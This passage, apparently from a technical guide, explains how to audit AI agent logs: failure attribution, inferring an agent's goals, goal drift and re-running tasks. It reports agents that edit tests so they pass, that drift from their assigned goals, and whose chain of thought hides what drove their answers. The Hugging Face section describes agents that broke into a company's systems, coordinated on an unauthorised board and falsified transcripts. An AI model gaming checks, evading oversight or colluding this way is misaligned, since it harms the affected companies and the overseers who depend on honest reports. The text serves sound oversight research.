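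*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces a real example in which a group of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and the system answered five instead of six at step 19. The table contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, so the search had worked and the error was in the comparison. If the log had not included the table, a reader could not have told which of the two had failed.

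### Can a log reveal a reversal?

A log can show that a step completed a sub-goal but made the rest of the task harder. How much it shows depends on which of the four mechanisms caused the difficulty.

| How the step did harm | What a full log shows | What the reader may need from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| It undid another condition | A sub-goal check that used to pass now fails | Very little, if the software repeats every check |
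| It used up a shared budget | The balance before and after, and the known prices of what remains | Prices that the agent never looked up |
| It closed off an option | The action itself | Whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the task needed the lost option |
| It produced a faulty result | The result and the steps that relied on it | The correct value |

The easiest problems to find in a log are steps that break a condition the task depends on or use up a budget. When upgrading a shared library stops another program from running, the reader can trace the failed check to the upgrade. Steps that remove an option the agent may need later are harder to find, because the log of an agent wiping a disk looks the same whether or not a good copy of the data exists. If a tool returns the wrong refund status without an error, the log may contain nothing that contradicts it, and the reader has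 to ask the seller.

Whatever the mechanism, the log never contains the size of the effect, because the advantage compares the action with what else the agent might have done, and the log records only what it did. The travel log shows that slack fell by $140 at step 4, but not that the purchase had an advantage of −0.49, which depends on how often the agent succeeds after buying each flight. Suppose the hotel usually gave discounts, so that the agent succeeded 85% of the time after buying the expensive flight. V before the purchase would then be 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.885, and the advantage only about −0.04. A run in which the agent didn't get the discount could still leave the same log. If the cheap airline often cancelled its flights, the advantage could even be positive. An audit of the log can therefore identify steps that may have done harm and give reasons for suspecting them,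 but confirming that a step did harm takes further runs.

A reader should also be free to conclude that the log doesn't show where the failure began. Zhu and Pu tested whether models would do this by giving them pairs of runs with different faults but identical visible records, and telling them to report insufficient evidence in such cases. On the more detailed records, Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin 12.5% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.4% and GPT-5.5 87.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so every time. Asking the models to rule out other explanations first reduced the rates for the first three to 0%, 13.9% and 38.9%, but made no difference to the other two. It also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline to name an origin more often when the log did show one. A model's confident verdict is therefore weak evidence that the log supports it.

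### Decisive errors

Researchers call the search for the responsible step *failure attribution*. Most of them use a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, who studied systems in which several agents take turns. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i makes a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps adjust. Call the new trajectory τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if

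Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the *decisive error* is the earliest one. In the travel log it is step 4, because the agent could still have completed the trip after buying the cheaper flight.

Which error counts as decisive depends on how the later steps change once a step is corrected. Zhang and colleagues write that they change "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make harmless slips decisive. Suppose the agent had clicked the wrong link at step 1 and gone straight back. If that click and every later action are corrected, the trip succeeds, so the click would be the decisive error. The people who labelled the logs avoided this by looking for mistakes serious enough to cause the failure. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the run continue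 from the corrected step. If that means the agent continues as it normally would, the harmless click is no longer decisive, but the outcome depends on chance, since the travel agent still fails 10% of the time after the cheap flight.

Chen and colleagues look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. In the travel log that is step 5, when the agent paid for the room, because a hotel discount could have rescued the trip until then. They also consider who was supposed to catch a mistake. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent assigned to verify facts lets it through, they attribute the failure to the second. Two people using different definitions can read the same log correctly and name different steps, so anyone who hires several readers should settle the definition first.

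### How far people agree

Who&When, a dataset by Zhang and colleagues, contains the 184 failed runs that Chen and colleagues later reviewed. In 126 of them, an algorithm assembled a team of agents for the task, and the logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system of five agents, and their logs have up to 130 steps.

Three experts divided up the Who&When logs. For each log, they identified the agent and step at fault, explained the mistake, and noted any doubts. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, then checked one another's labels. The work took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per log, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels. The experts reasoned about what a correction would have changed, but did not replay the runs to check. A method's accuracy on Who&When therefore measures how often it agrees with the experts,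 who may sometimes be wrong.

Chen and colleagues had experts label their runs independently before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step.

People seem to agree more when they judge each step separately. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two experts marked each of 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful, and gave the same mark 89.1% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.767). In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators judged whether each of 2,264 actions on a computer fitted the task. Their Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for more than two people, was 0.84. These figures come from different logs and partly different measures. The experts in the first study could also consult labels from three language models, and in the second an annotator had already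 removed uninformative steps. Still, the difference is what one would expect, because deciding whether a step was wrong usually takes less imagination than deciding how the run would have gone without it.

### How often models find the step

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using GPT-4o to find the decisive error. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the error. On the hand-crafted system, reading one step at a time was the most accurate method, at 8.77%, compared with 4.16% for choosing a step at random. On the short logs, where guessing would score 19.06%, the same method scored 25.51% when the model knew the correct answer to the task and 15.31% when it didn't. On the longest logs, all three methods had close to zero accuracy. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length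 before answering, reached 13.79% on the hand-crafted system.

Later methods are closer to the manual procedure. FALAT first writes down how the task should go, without looking at the intermediate steps, so that the agent's reasoning can't mislead it. It then traces how the steps depend on one another, keeps up to three suspect steps, and assesses whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. Its best results are 46.0% on the short logs and 29.1% on the hand-crafted ones, though each came from a different language model. Rafi and colleagues also ran an earlier method, CHIEF, with the same models.

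Liao and colleagues start at the step where the failure became visible and work backwards to find its sources. They look separately for loops in which agents repeat an action without making progress. The table compares results on all 184 logs, with no method given the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Language model | Short logs (126) | Hand-crafted system (58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 19.1% | 4.2% |
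| Zhang and colleagues, one step at a time | GPT-4o | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| CHIEF, run by Rafi and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.0% | 10.3% |
| FALAT | DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0% | 29.1% |
| CHIEF, run by Rafi and colleagues | MiniMax 2.5 | 37.3% | 17.0% |
| FALAT | MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |

The two GPT-4o rows are the most informative comparison because they use the same family of model. On the hand-crafted system, tracing errors backwards found nearly four times as many decisive errors as reading forwards. Some of the improvement may come from tuning, because Liao and colleagues' method includes rules for dividing responsibility, for instance between an agent that wrote a plan and one that carried it out, and these rules may happen to match how the experts assign it. With three newer models in place of GPT-4o, the method scored between 24.6%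 and 29.3% on the hand-crafted system.

Comparisons between papers are much less reliable. Liao and colleagues list CHIEF at 29.3% on the hand-crafted system, but Rafi and colleagues obtained only 10.3% to 17.0% with it. Three other papers from October 2026 used the logs differently, so they need separate treatment.

Deng and colleagues pooled all 184 logs and reached between 48.9% and 52.7%, at least 7.6 points above the best of seven rival methods using the same model. Short logs make up two-thirds of the pool, so these figures shouldn't be compared directly with the results on the hand-crafted logs. Pooling Liao and colleagues' results in the same way gives 44.6%, but they used an older model.

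*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for unusual patterns in a model's internal activity as it processes each step. Tested on half of the logs with a 9-billion-parameter model, the method scored 47.6% on the short logs and 34.5% on the hand-crafted ones, compared with 39.7% and 21.8% for the best competing method using the same model.

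Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked recent models to name the step. Claude Opus 5 found it in 50.8% of the short logs and 35.7% of the hand-crafted ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.0% and 39.3%. The hand-crafted percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 such logs, in which case the two models would differ by one log. Even so, a plain request to a 2026 model seems to work about as well as an elaborate procedure with GPT-4o. Both approaches still name the wrong step in most of the hand-crafted logs.

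Zheng and colleagues also found that the internal activity of small models can contain more information about the error than their answers do. With the best prompt, Qwen 7B named the right step in 7.1% of the hand-crafted logs. A simple classifier, trained on labelled examples of the model's internal activity, found it in 28.6%.

Models often choose a step after the actual error. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues attribute this to *downstream contamination*, in which the steps after an error inherit its effects and can look worse than the error itself. In one of their examples, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spent the following steps trying and failing to recover. A model could similarly choose the refused payment in the travel log, especially because buying the flight looked like progress.

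A prediction that is off by a few steps can still save a reader time. With MiniMax 2.5, FALAT identified the exact step in 25.9% of the hand-crafted logs and came within five steps in 53.4%. Checking five steps on either side of the predicted one means reading 11 steps, which is a small part of a 100-step log but most of a log with fewer than 17 steps, as some of these have.

Errors that researchers plant are much easier to find. On Who&When Pro, a newer collection built by inserting errors into runs, Deng and colleagues' method reached 80.3%. But the same language model scored 69.7% by reading the whole log at once, compared with 17.9% on Who&When. Some of the newer logs also have more than one accepted answer. A high score on planted errors is therefore poor evidence that a tool will work on an agent's own mistakes.

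### Searching many logs

Reading a thousand logs at 27 minutes each would take about 460 hours. If the software records progress and slack at every step, a short program can do the first pass. It can list each step that raised the progress score while spending pushed the slack below zero, and each step after which an earlier check began to fail. It can also list irreversible actions that the agent took before it knew the price of everything it still had to buy. The program should cover successful runs too. Someone should then read the flagged logs and a random sample of the others to find what the program misses.

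*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for labelling the steps in such logs. The paper notes that monitoring platforms record what agents do but offer no structured way to label it. With the tool, a model proposes a set of labels from a sample of logs, and the investigator edits it. The model then answers questions about each step, and a person answers the same questions afterwards. Two models that labelled the same logs agreed 91% of the time (kappa 0.82). Seeing the model's answers may influence the person, so it is worth having someone label a few logs without them.

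Broad labels are more reliable than detailed ones. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three models labelled 523 passages from agents' logs with a type of action and a sub-type. All three agreed on both labels for 330 passages (63%), and they agreed more often on the type alone. An investigator might start with broad labels such as "purchase" or "search" and add finer categories only for the flagged steps.

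Labels that are too unreliable for a single run can still show a pattern across many. Zhang and colleagues' methods usually picked the wrong step, yet all three correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures. If a model labels the flight purchase as the cause in 300 of 400 failed trips, the purchase is worth investigating even though many of the individual labels will be wrong. Counting doesn't remove a consistent bias, though, so a model that always picks late steps will label the refused payment as the cause in every log.

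### What the benchmarks miss

Who&When contains only failed runs, as does the collection of annotated runs by Chen and colleagues, so neither includes reversals in runs that succeeded anyway. Fan and colleagues labelled 472 successful runs and 528 failed ones. In the successful runs, between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps were incorrect or harmful, depending on the type of task.

Asking for one earliest error also oversimplifies some failures. Suppose the travel agent buys the $480 flight, then adds a $40 bag and a $50 seat upgrade. The trip now costs $1,020, and removing either extra would bring it within budget. Under the definition, the bag is the error because it came first, although the upgrade cost more. If each extra had cost $80, removing one would not have been enough. Rafi and colleagues' definition allows for a set of steps that must be corrected together, but they test for only a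 single step. They acknowledge that their method may be less precise when several interacting errors cause a failure.

The labels in Who&When also don't record whether the faulty step completed a sub-goal, so a method's score doesn't measure how well it finds reversals in particular. Fan and colleagues give each step only one label, which causes a related problem. A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, and −1 if it is incorrect or harmful. Buying the $620 flight arguably fits both. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. If the labeller marks the flight as harmful, the room booking that follows may get the same mark, in which case the labels don't show where the problem began.

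A benchmark for reversals would need two labels for each step, one for whether it completed a sub-goal and one for whether it lowered the chance of success. People can supply the first label reliably, as the labellers for *OSWorld-Pro* did. The second requires comparison runs in which the agent takes a different action at that step.

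## Telling which goal the agent is pursuing

How to fix a reversal depends on why the agent took the step. Suppose the travel agent bought the $620 flight because it never added up the costs. It had the right goal but planned badly, so a running budget would probably help. But training can also turn a means into an end. If the agent bought the flight because it treats making bookings as the goal, it did what it was trying to do, and showing it the budget would change little.

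Three descriptions of an agent's goal can differ:

- The *assigned goal* is the final objective as the instructions state it, such as a flight, a room and a pass for at most $1,000.
- The *declared goal* is the one the agent names in its plan, reasoning or messages.
- The *inferred goal* is the one that best explains the agent's actions, whatever it says.

An agent might write "I'll keep the trip under $1,000" and then buy whatever is listed first on each page. Its stated goal matches the assigned one, but its actions better fit the goal "make three bookings".

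An inferred goal is a tool for predicting behaviour and need not describe anything inside the model. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Technical Report*, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that treating a complex system as a rational agent with goals can be useful. An investigator should therefore prefer one inferred goal to another only if it predicts the agent's actions better.

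### Inferring a goal from actions

*Bayesian inverse planning* is a method for inferring an agent's goals and beliefs from its behaviour. As *AutoToM* (2025) explains, the observer starts with a model of how an agent's goals and beliefs lead to actions, then works backwards. With two candidate goals, each action changes the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × P(action | second goal) / P(action | first goal).

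Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug. Before reading the log, the investigator assigns a probability of 0.9 that the agent's goal is to fix the bug and 0.1 that its goal is to make the tests pass, or odds of 1 to 9 for the second goal.

The agent then edits a test file. The investigator estimates that an agent trying to fix the bug would do this 2% of the time, and one trying only to make the tests pass would do it 30% of the time. The second figure is 15 times the first, so the odds in favor of "make the tests pass" become 15 to 9, a probability of 62.5%. Next, the agent adds a line that returns the expected answer for one particular input. The estimates for this are 5% and 40%, a ratio of 8, so the odds become 120 to 9, or about 13 to 1, a probability of 93%.

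That result depends heavily on the estimates, as the table shows.

| Assumptions | Odds for "make the tests pass" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 13.3 to 1 | 93% |
| The prior for this goal is 0.01 instead of 0.1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| Many tests are out of date, so a bug-fixer edits them 15% of the time | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| A bug-fixer also special-cases inputs 20% of the time | 0.4 to 1 | 31% |
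| The original estimates, but a bug-fixer who has edited a test goes on to special-case an input 30% of the time | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |

The last row matters because the two actions may have a common cause. If the agent misunderstands what the function should return, it might change the test and then special-case the input while still trying to fix the bug. The second action then adds little evidence, and multiplying by 8 overstates that evidence.

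An investigator can estimate the likelihoods by telling one set of agents to fix the bug properly and another to do whatever makes the tests pass, then counting what each set does. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes an approximation that takes less work. It gets the likelihoods from a language model and chooses the goal with the highest total likelihood, ignoring the prior. In the bug example, the odds in favour of the second goal are 120 to 1 without the prior and 13 to 1 with it.

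Most steps in a log don't help show which goal the agent is pursuing. A coding agent would read the error message and run the tests whether it was pursuing the whole task or only the sub-goal, so the likelihood ratio for those steps is close to 1. A log of 200 steps might contain only two that help distinguish the goals.

A reversal can be weak evidence too. Suppose an agent trying to arrange the whole trip buys the $620 flight 30% of the time, and an agent trying only to make bookings buys it 50% of the time. If the investigator initially gives the second goal a 10% probability, seeing the purchase raises that to only 16%. Paying for the room afterwards may be better evidence, since an agent trying to arrange the whole trip has a strong reason to look for a discount first.

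### Bad planning can look like a different goal

These inferences assume something about how competent the agent is. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) makes the assumption explicit by giving the probability of an action as

P(a | g) = exp(−β C(a, g)) / Σ exp(−β C(a′, g)),

where C(a, g) is the estimated cost of the best plan for goal g after taking action a, and the sum covers every available action. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the cheapest option. When β is large, the agent almost always does, and when β is near zero, it chooses almost at random.

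Suppose the coding agent can either repair the code or edit the test. Editing the test is worth three units less than repairing the code to an agent that wants to fix the bug, and three units more to one that wants passing tests. If the agent edits the test, the likelihood ratio in favor of "make the tests pass" is e^(3β), where β represents the agent's competence. If β is 1, the ratio is about 20, which raises the probability of that goal from 10% to 69%. If β is 0.1, the ratio is only 1.35 and the probability rises to 13%. An investigator who overestimates the agent's competence will therefore mistake its blunders for signs of another goal.

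Steps that serve both goals show how competent the agent is, even though they don't show which goal it is pursuing. If the agent often runs the wrong command or misreads error messages in those steps, a strange edit is weaker evidence that it is pursuing a different goal.

A single β still assumes that mistakes are random, but a language model's mistakes may not be. An agent that loses track of the budget whenever it reads a long page will overspend repeatedly, which looks like a preference. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) questions whether the assumptions behind this family of methods hold for agents built on language models. It also cites a proof that differences between the agent's picture of the world and the real one limit what an observer can learn about its goals.

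False beliefs cause a similar problem. An agent that is trying to book the whole trip but wrongly believes that the hotel always gives discounts will buy the $620 flight. Inverse planning is a way to infer the belief and the goal together, but several combinations may explain the same actions equally well.

### Changing the task

A better method is to change the task so that the candidate goals call for different actions. For example, the investigator could add a test that is plainly wrong. An agent that wants to fix the bug should leave the correct code alone and report the bad test, while an agent that only wants passing tests has to break the code or alter the test. Suppose the first kind of agent would break the code or alter the test 5% of the time, and the second kind 80% of the time. Seeing an agent do so in one run then multiplies the odds that it is the second kind rather than the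 first by 16.

For the travel agent, the investigator could cut the budget to $900 when the cheapest trip costs $930. An agent whose goal is the whole trip should report the problem before spending anything, while one whose goal is only to make bookings should start buying. But an agent that fails to add up the costs would also start buying. To distinguish bad planning from a different goal, the investigator can correct one possible cause at a time and check whether the agent still starts buying.

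| Why the agent might buy the $620 flight | Change to the task | Likely result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't add up the costs | Show the cheapest total for the trip next to each fare | It buys the $480 flight |
| It expected a hotel discount | State that the hotel gives no discounts | It buys the $480 flight |
| It took the budget as a suggestion | State that a trip over $1,000 counts as a failure | It buys the $480 flight |
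| It copied expensive purchases from earlier in its context | Remove those purchases from its context | It buys the $480 flight |
| It only wants the bookings made | Make any of the changes above | It still buys whichever flight is easiest to book |

The cheap flight should take slightly more effort to book in these tests. Otherwise, an agent whose only goal is to make bookings has no reason to avoid it, and buying it would not show which goal the agent is pursuing. The investigator also needs to run each version several times, because the agent's choices vary.

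### Experiments on goal drift

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Arike and colleagues measured it in a simulated investment fund where two goals always call for different purchases, so you can tell which goal each purchase serves. For example, the agent's assigned goal might be to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, while some of the available shares are more profitable.

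One version tests whether an agent will mistake a means for an end. Its instructions are to pursue profit first, then return to cutting emissions once the fund reaches a certain size, which the agent has to check for itself. All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs. Agents generally drifted more through inaction, by failing to sell shares they had bought for profit, than through purchases.

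The score for purchases compares each run with a baseline run in which the same agent pursued the assigned goal from the start, with no pressure to do otherwise. If the agent put 80% of its money into the right shares in the baseline and 60% in the test, its score is 0.2. Subtracting the two removes some of the effect of ordinary incompetence.

However, a drifting agent may just be repeating itself rather than pursuing profit as a goal. Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token, and drift mostly fell, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier responses with meaningless text, drift rose with the number of such examples. This suggests that agents copy patterns from their context, but most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

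*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Messages urged the agents to care about the environment instead of their assigned goal, profit. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o mini kept almost entirely to the profit goal. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued its drift away from profit. So drift by one agent can change which goal the next agent appears to pursue.

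In the hardest version, GPT-4o mini spent 32 steps on a temporary environmental goal, and ten more on it after it should have switched to profit, before a newer model took over. The drift score for a fully invested fund in this experiment is the fraction of its money in the wrong stocks, so an agent that buys only the right stocks but leaves half the fund in the wrong ones scores 0.5. Of the newer models, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but didn't sell the old ones.

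Menon and colleagues count this as drift, because the instructions told the agents to use the whole budget and the same models had recovered fully in other settings. A reader who looked only at the purchases would conclude that the agents had the right goal. Both readings are reasonable, and the difference between them shows why an investigator should look at what an agent fails to do as well as what it does.

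Some apparent drift also came from the instructions. GPT-5-mini followed the profit goal consistently when the prompt explicitly said to include shares the fund already held, but struggled to follow it fully otherwise. Most other models improved slightly or not at all with the explicit prompt. The models recovered much better when Menon and colleagues moved the experiment to a simulated emergency room, so the rates from the investment fund may not apply elsewhere.

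Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) separate incompetence from preference more directly in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave coding agents 12 tasks and a rule, such as to write passwords into the code for convenience, and gave other agents the opposite rule. They tested each rule with and without comments in the code that argued for breaking it. An agent that is just bad at following rules should break a rule and its opposite about equally often.

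GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly broke rules that conflicted with security or privacy and followed rules that supported them. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini was told to reuse an earlier login check to save time, while comments argued for repeating the check. By the ninth task, it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. The agents may have been following values from their training, and an investigator who considered only the assigned goal and its sub-goals would miss this.

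Saebo and colleagues also detected violations in two ways. A program searched the code for them, and a language model looked for signs that the agent had planned them. With the convenience rule and no opposing comments, the program found that violations by GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increased over time, but the language model found no matching plans. The researchers suggest that these agents may have broken the rule by accident. That is plausible, but an agent can also break a rule deliberately without writing down why.

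### What the agent says about its goal

Arike and colleagues relied on the agents' trades because a model's account of its own motives can be wrong. They also asked each agent to state its goal at the end of the run, and the answers largely agreed with its behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which drifted least, never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, did so in a large majority of runs. Answers and behaviour agreed less in Menon and colleagues' experiments, where several models named the right goal and then failed to pursue it.

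An agent's stated goal is more informative when it differs from the assigned one, because any agent can repeat its instructions. Suppose agents with the right goal restate it correctly 95% of the time, and agents with another goal do so 70% of the time. A correct statement then multiplies the odds that an agent is pursuing another goal by only 0.74, while an incorrect one multiplies them by 6.

Many models also write out their reasoning before acting, in a *chain of thought*. This can reveal more than a final message but may leave out what influenced the action. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of how much the chain of thought reveals in Astra, its newest model at the time. In some tests, researchers changed the task, such as by adding a hint, and a second model had to judge whether the change had influenced Astra's answer. In others, the second model had to identify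 which steps Astra had taken, or whether it had cheated on a coding task.

The second model generally did much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and final answers. But at most reasoning lengths, Astra's reasoning revealed less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the two models' reasoning was equally long.

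Even then, in two sets of tests, the change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but Astra still gave what looked like an independent justification in its reasoning. In one of these sets, which used health questions, Astra acknowledged the influence in its final answers more often than its predecessor did. An investigator should therefore read both the reasoning and the final answer.

An agent's wording can also hide its goal. On coding tasks that the models couldn't complete honestly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often described its own as ordinary code organization. OpenAI notes that Astra's wording is not necessarily deliberate concealment, but searching the reasoning for words like "cheat" or "bypass" will miss workarounds described this way.

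An agent's written reasoning can even be unrelated to its answer. When OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except a trivia question, Astra filled its chain of thought with a description of a quiet room and still answered correctly. An agent that can recall an answer doesn't need to write out its reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could use unrelated text to hide the reasoning that harder tasks require. Even so, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need methods besides reading the chain of thought.

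### Inferring motive in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to find out why. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and the messages the agents sent one another on an unauthorized message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

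The assigned goal was to solve each task by one intended method. Many tasks were impossible to solve that way, and the agents began looking for other ways to get a passing score. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main goal in the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The order of events supports this, because the agents had already found another way to produce the answers before the attack and so had little need to steal them. Their reasoning and messages also show that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by the wrong method. One agent that had coordinated much of the group's work seemed to lose interest when the attack produced nothing useful for its plans.

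The agents wrongly believed that the scorer read transcripts. In fact, they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. An investigator who knew how the scoring worked, but not what the agents believed, would see that they didn't need the attack to pass and might wrongly infer that they wanted access to Hugging Face for its own sake.

Some agents risked failing their own task to take part in experiments that could produce information for the others, so a desire to pass their own tasks doesn't explain everything they did. Wijk and colleagues found that agents thought the shared research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. Agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate, but the investigation did not test whether that caused the behaviour.

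The evidence has several weaknesses. Most of the transcripts OpenAI shared came from a search for agents that had used the message board, so the conclusions about motive may not apply to the tens of thousands of other agents in the experiments. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications but could not rule out subtler ones.

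Wijk and colleagues also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on that model. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about without question, so its summaries may make the agents' motives look better than they were. In a smaller audit, the auditor can guard against this by inferring the goal from the agent's actions before reading its explanation.

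### When the evaluator guesses the goal

Automatic evaluators often have to infer the user's goal rather than the agent's. Strands Agents' *Goal success rate evaluator* has a language model read the whole conversation and decide whether the agent achieved everything the user wanted. If the developer supplies no explicit criteria, the model also infers the user's goals.

Suppose the traveller mentions the $1,000 limit once, and the agent then describes its job as "booking your flight, room and pass". If the evaluator adopts the agent's description, it will approve a trip that costs $1,070. The evaluator could also invent a requirement, such as a hotel next to the venue, and reject a good trip. In both cases, the evaluator's mistake would look like the agent's success or failure.

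Explicit criteria prevent this only if they match the assigned goal. In the documentation's example, a user asks to book a flight to Paris, and one criterion is that the agent "provided a booking confirmation or next steps". An agent could confirm the destination and date, explain how to book, and pass without booking anything. When an evaluator's verdict conflicts with the log, the investigator should have the evaluator write out the goal it used, then check that goal against the instructions before blaming the agent.

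## Re-running the task from a suspect step

An investigator can know why the travel agent bought the $620 flight without knowing how much the purchase hurt its chance of success, because the log doesn't contain what would have happened otherwise. To measure this, the investigator can restore the state just before the purchase and let the agent continue many times. Each continuation is a *re-run*. Half of the re-runs keep the original action and the other half use an alternative, and each half is an *arm*. The difference between the two arms' success rates is the measured effect of the step.

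### Choosing the alternative

Suppose the investigator restores the state before step 4 of the travel log, when the agent has seen both fares and bought nothing. If the agent still buys the $620 flight, it completes the trip 20% of the time. The right rate to compare this with depends on what the investigator wants to find out.

| What happens instead | Success rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
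| The agent chooses again | 69% | Was the step worse than what this agent usually does here? |
| The agent buys the $480 flight | 90% | Would a better action have helped? |
| The software skips the step | About 69%, because the agent still needs a flight and chooses again | Was the step worth taking at all? |

Only the first comparison measures the advantage, so only it shows whether the step was a reversal. It will miss a harmful step that the agent always takes, but trying a corrected action will expose that step. The correction should use only what the agent could have known, as when reading the log. Skipping a step works best when the step was optional. If the agent bought the $90 insurance, skipping that purchase would raise its success rate from 25% to 69%.

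When the agent chooses again, it picks the $620 flight 30% of the time, and in those runs the first comparison compares the purchase with itself. The difference is therefore 0.7 × 70 = 49 points, instead of the 70 points found with the corrected action.

### Why the original action needs new runs too

The comparison needs runs that keep the original action, because one recorded failure doesn't show how often the agent succeeds after that action. Suppose the investigator goes back to step 1, where the agent looked up the price of the conference pass, and lets it choose again. The agent now succeeds 69% of the time. Comparing that rate with the single recorded failure would make the price lookup look very harmful, even though it did no harm. The success rate rose because the agent also remade every later choice, including the flight.

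*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes this problem. Its method resamples the agent's choice at each step and compares the results with the recorded run. It then attributes the failure to the latest step where resampling still makes a clear difference. In the travel log, the method would select the room payment at step 5 because it was the last chance to save the run, even though the flight purchase did most of the harm.

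Rerunning the original action deals with the problem more directly. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) calls this a placebo. It tested how well language models could repair failed runs in a simulated retailer's back office, where agents issue refunds and handle product recalls. A model read the log of a failed run and chose one step and a replacement action. The software restored the state from before that step, and the original agent continued five times after the replacement action and five times after the original one. Across 62 failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo.

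The placebo mattered because agents often recovered without help. Canale and Soulis kept only failures from which the agent rarely recovered when restarted at its first irreversible action. Restarts from that action succeeded 3.5% of the time on average. But when they replayed the original action at a random step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. The chance of recovery depends on where the run restarts, so both arms have to start from the same step.

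*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 536 failures by teams of agents and found that restarting the whole task rarely helped. None of the three restart methods tested, two of which gave the agents feedback, fixed more than 6.9% of failures in three attempts, while a single correction at a suspicious step fixed 20.15%. Without any correction, the same failure came back in 68% of full restarts and in 81% of runs that repeated the recorded history up to a chosen point and continued from there. So even with the same history, about a fifth of the continuations did not end in the same failure.

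### How many runs it takes

Let p₁ and p₂ be the success rates that the investigator expects in the two arms. The number of runs needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the *significance level* at 5%, which is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the *power* at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. For success rates of 70% and 50%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 91 runs per arm.

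| Success rates to tell apart | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 70% and 60% | 353 |
| 70% and 50% | 91 |
| 69% and 20% (choosing again against the $620 flight) | 13 |
| 90% and 20% (the $480 flight against the $620 flight) | 4 |

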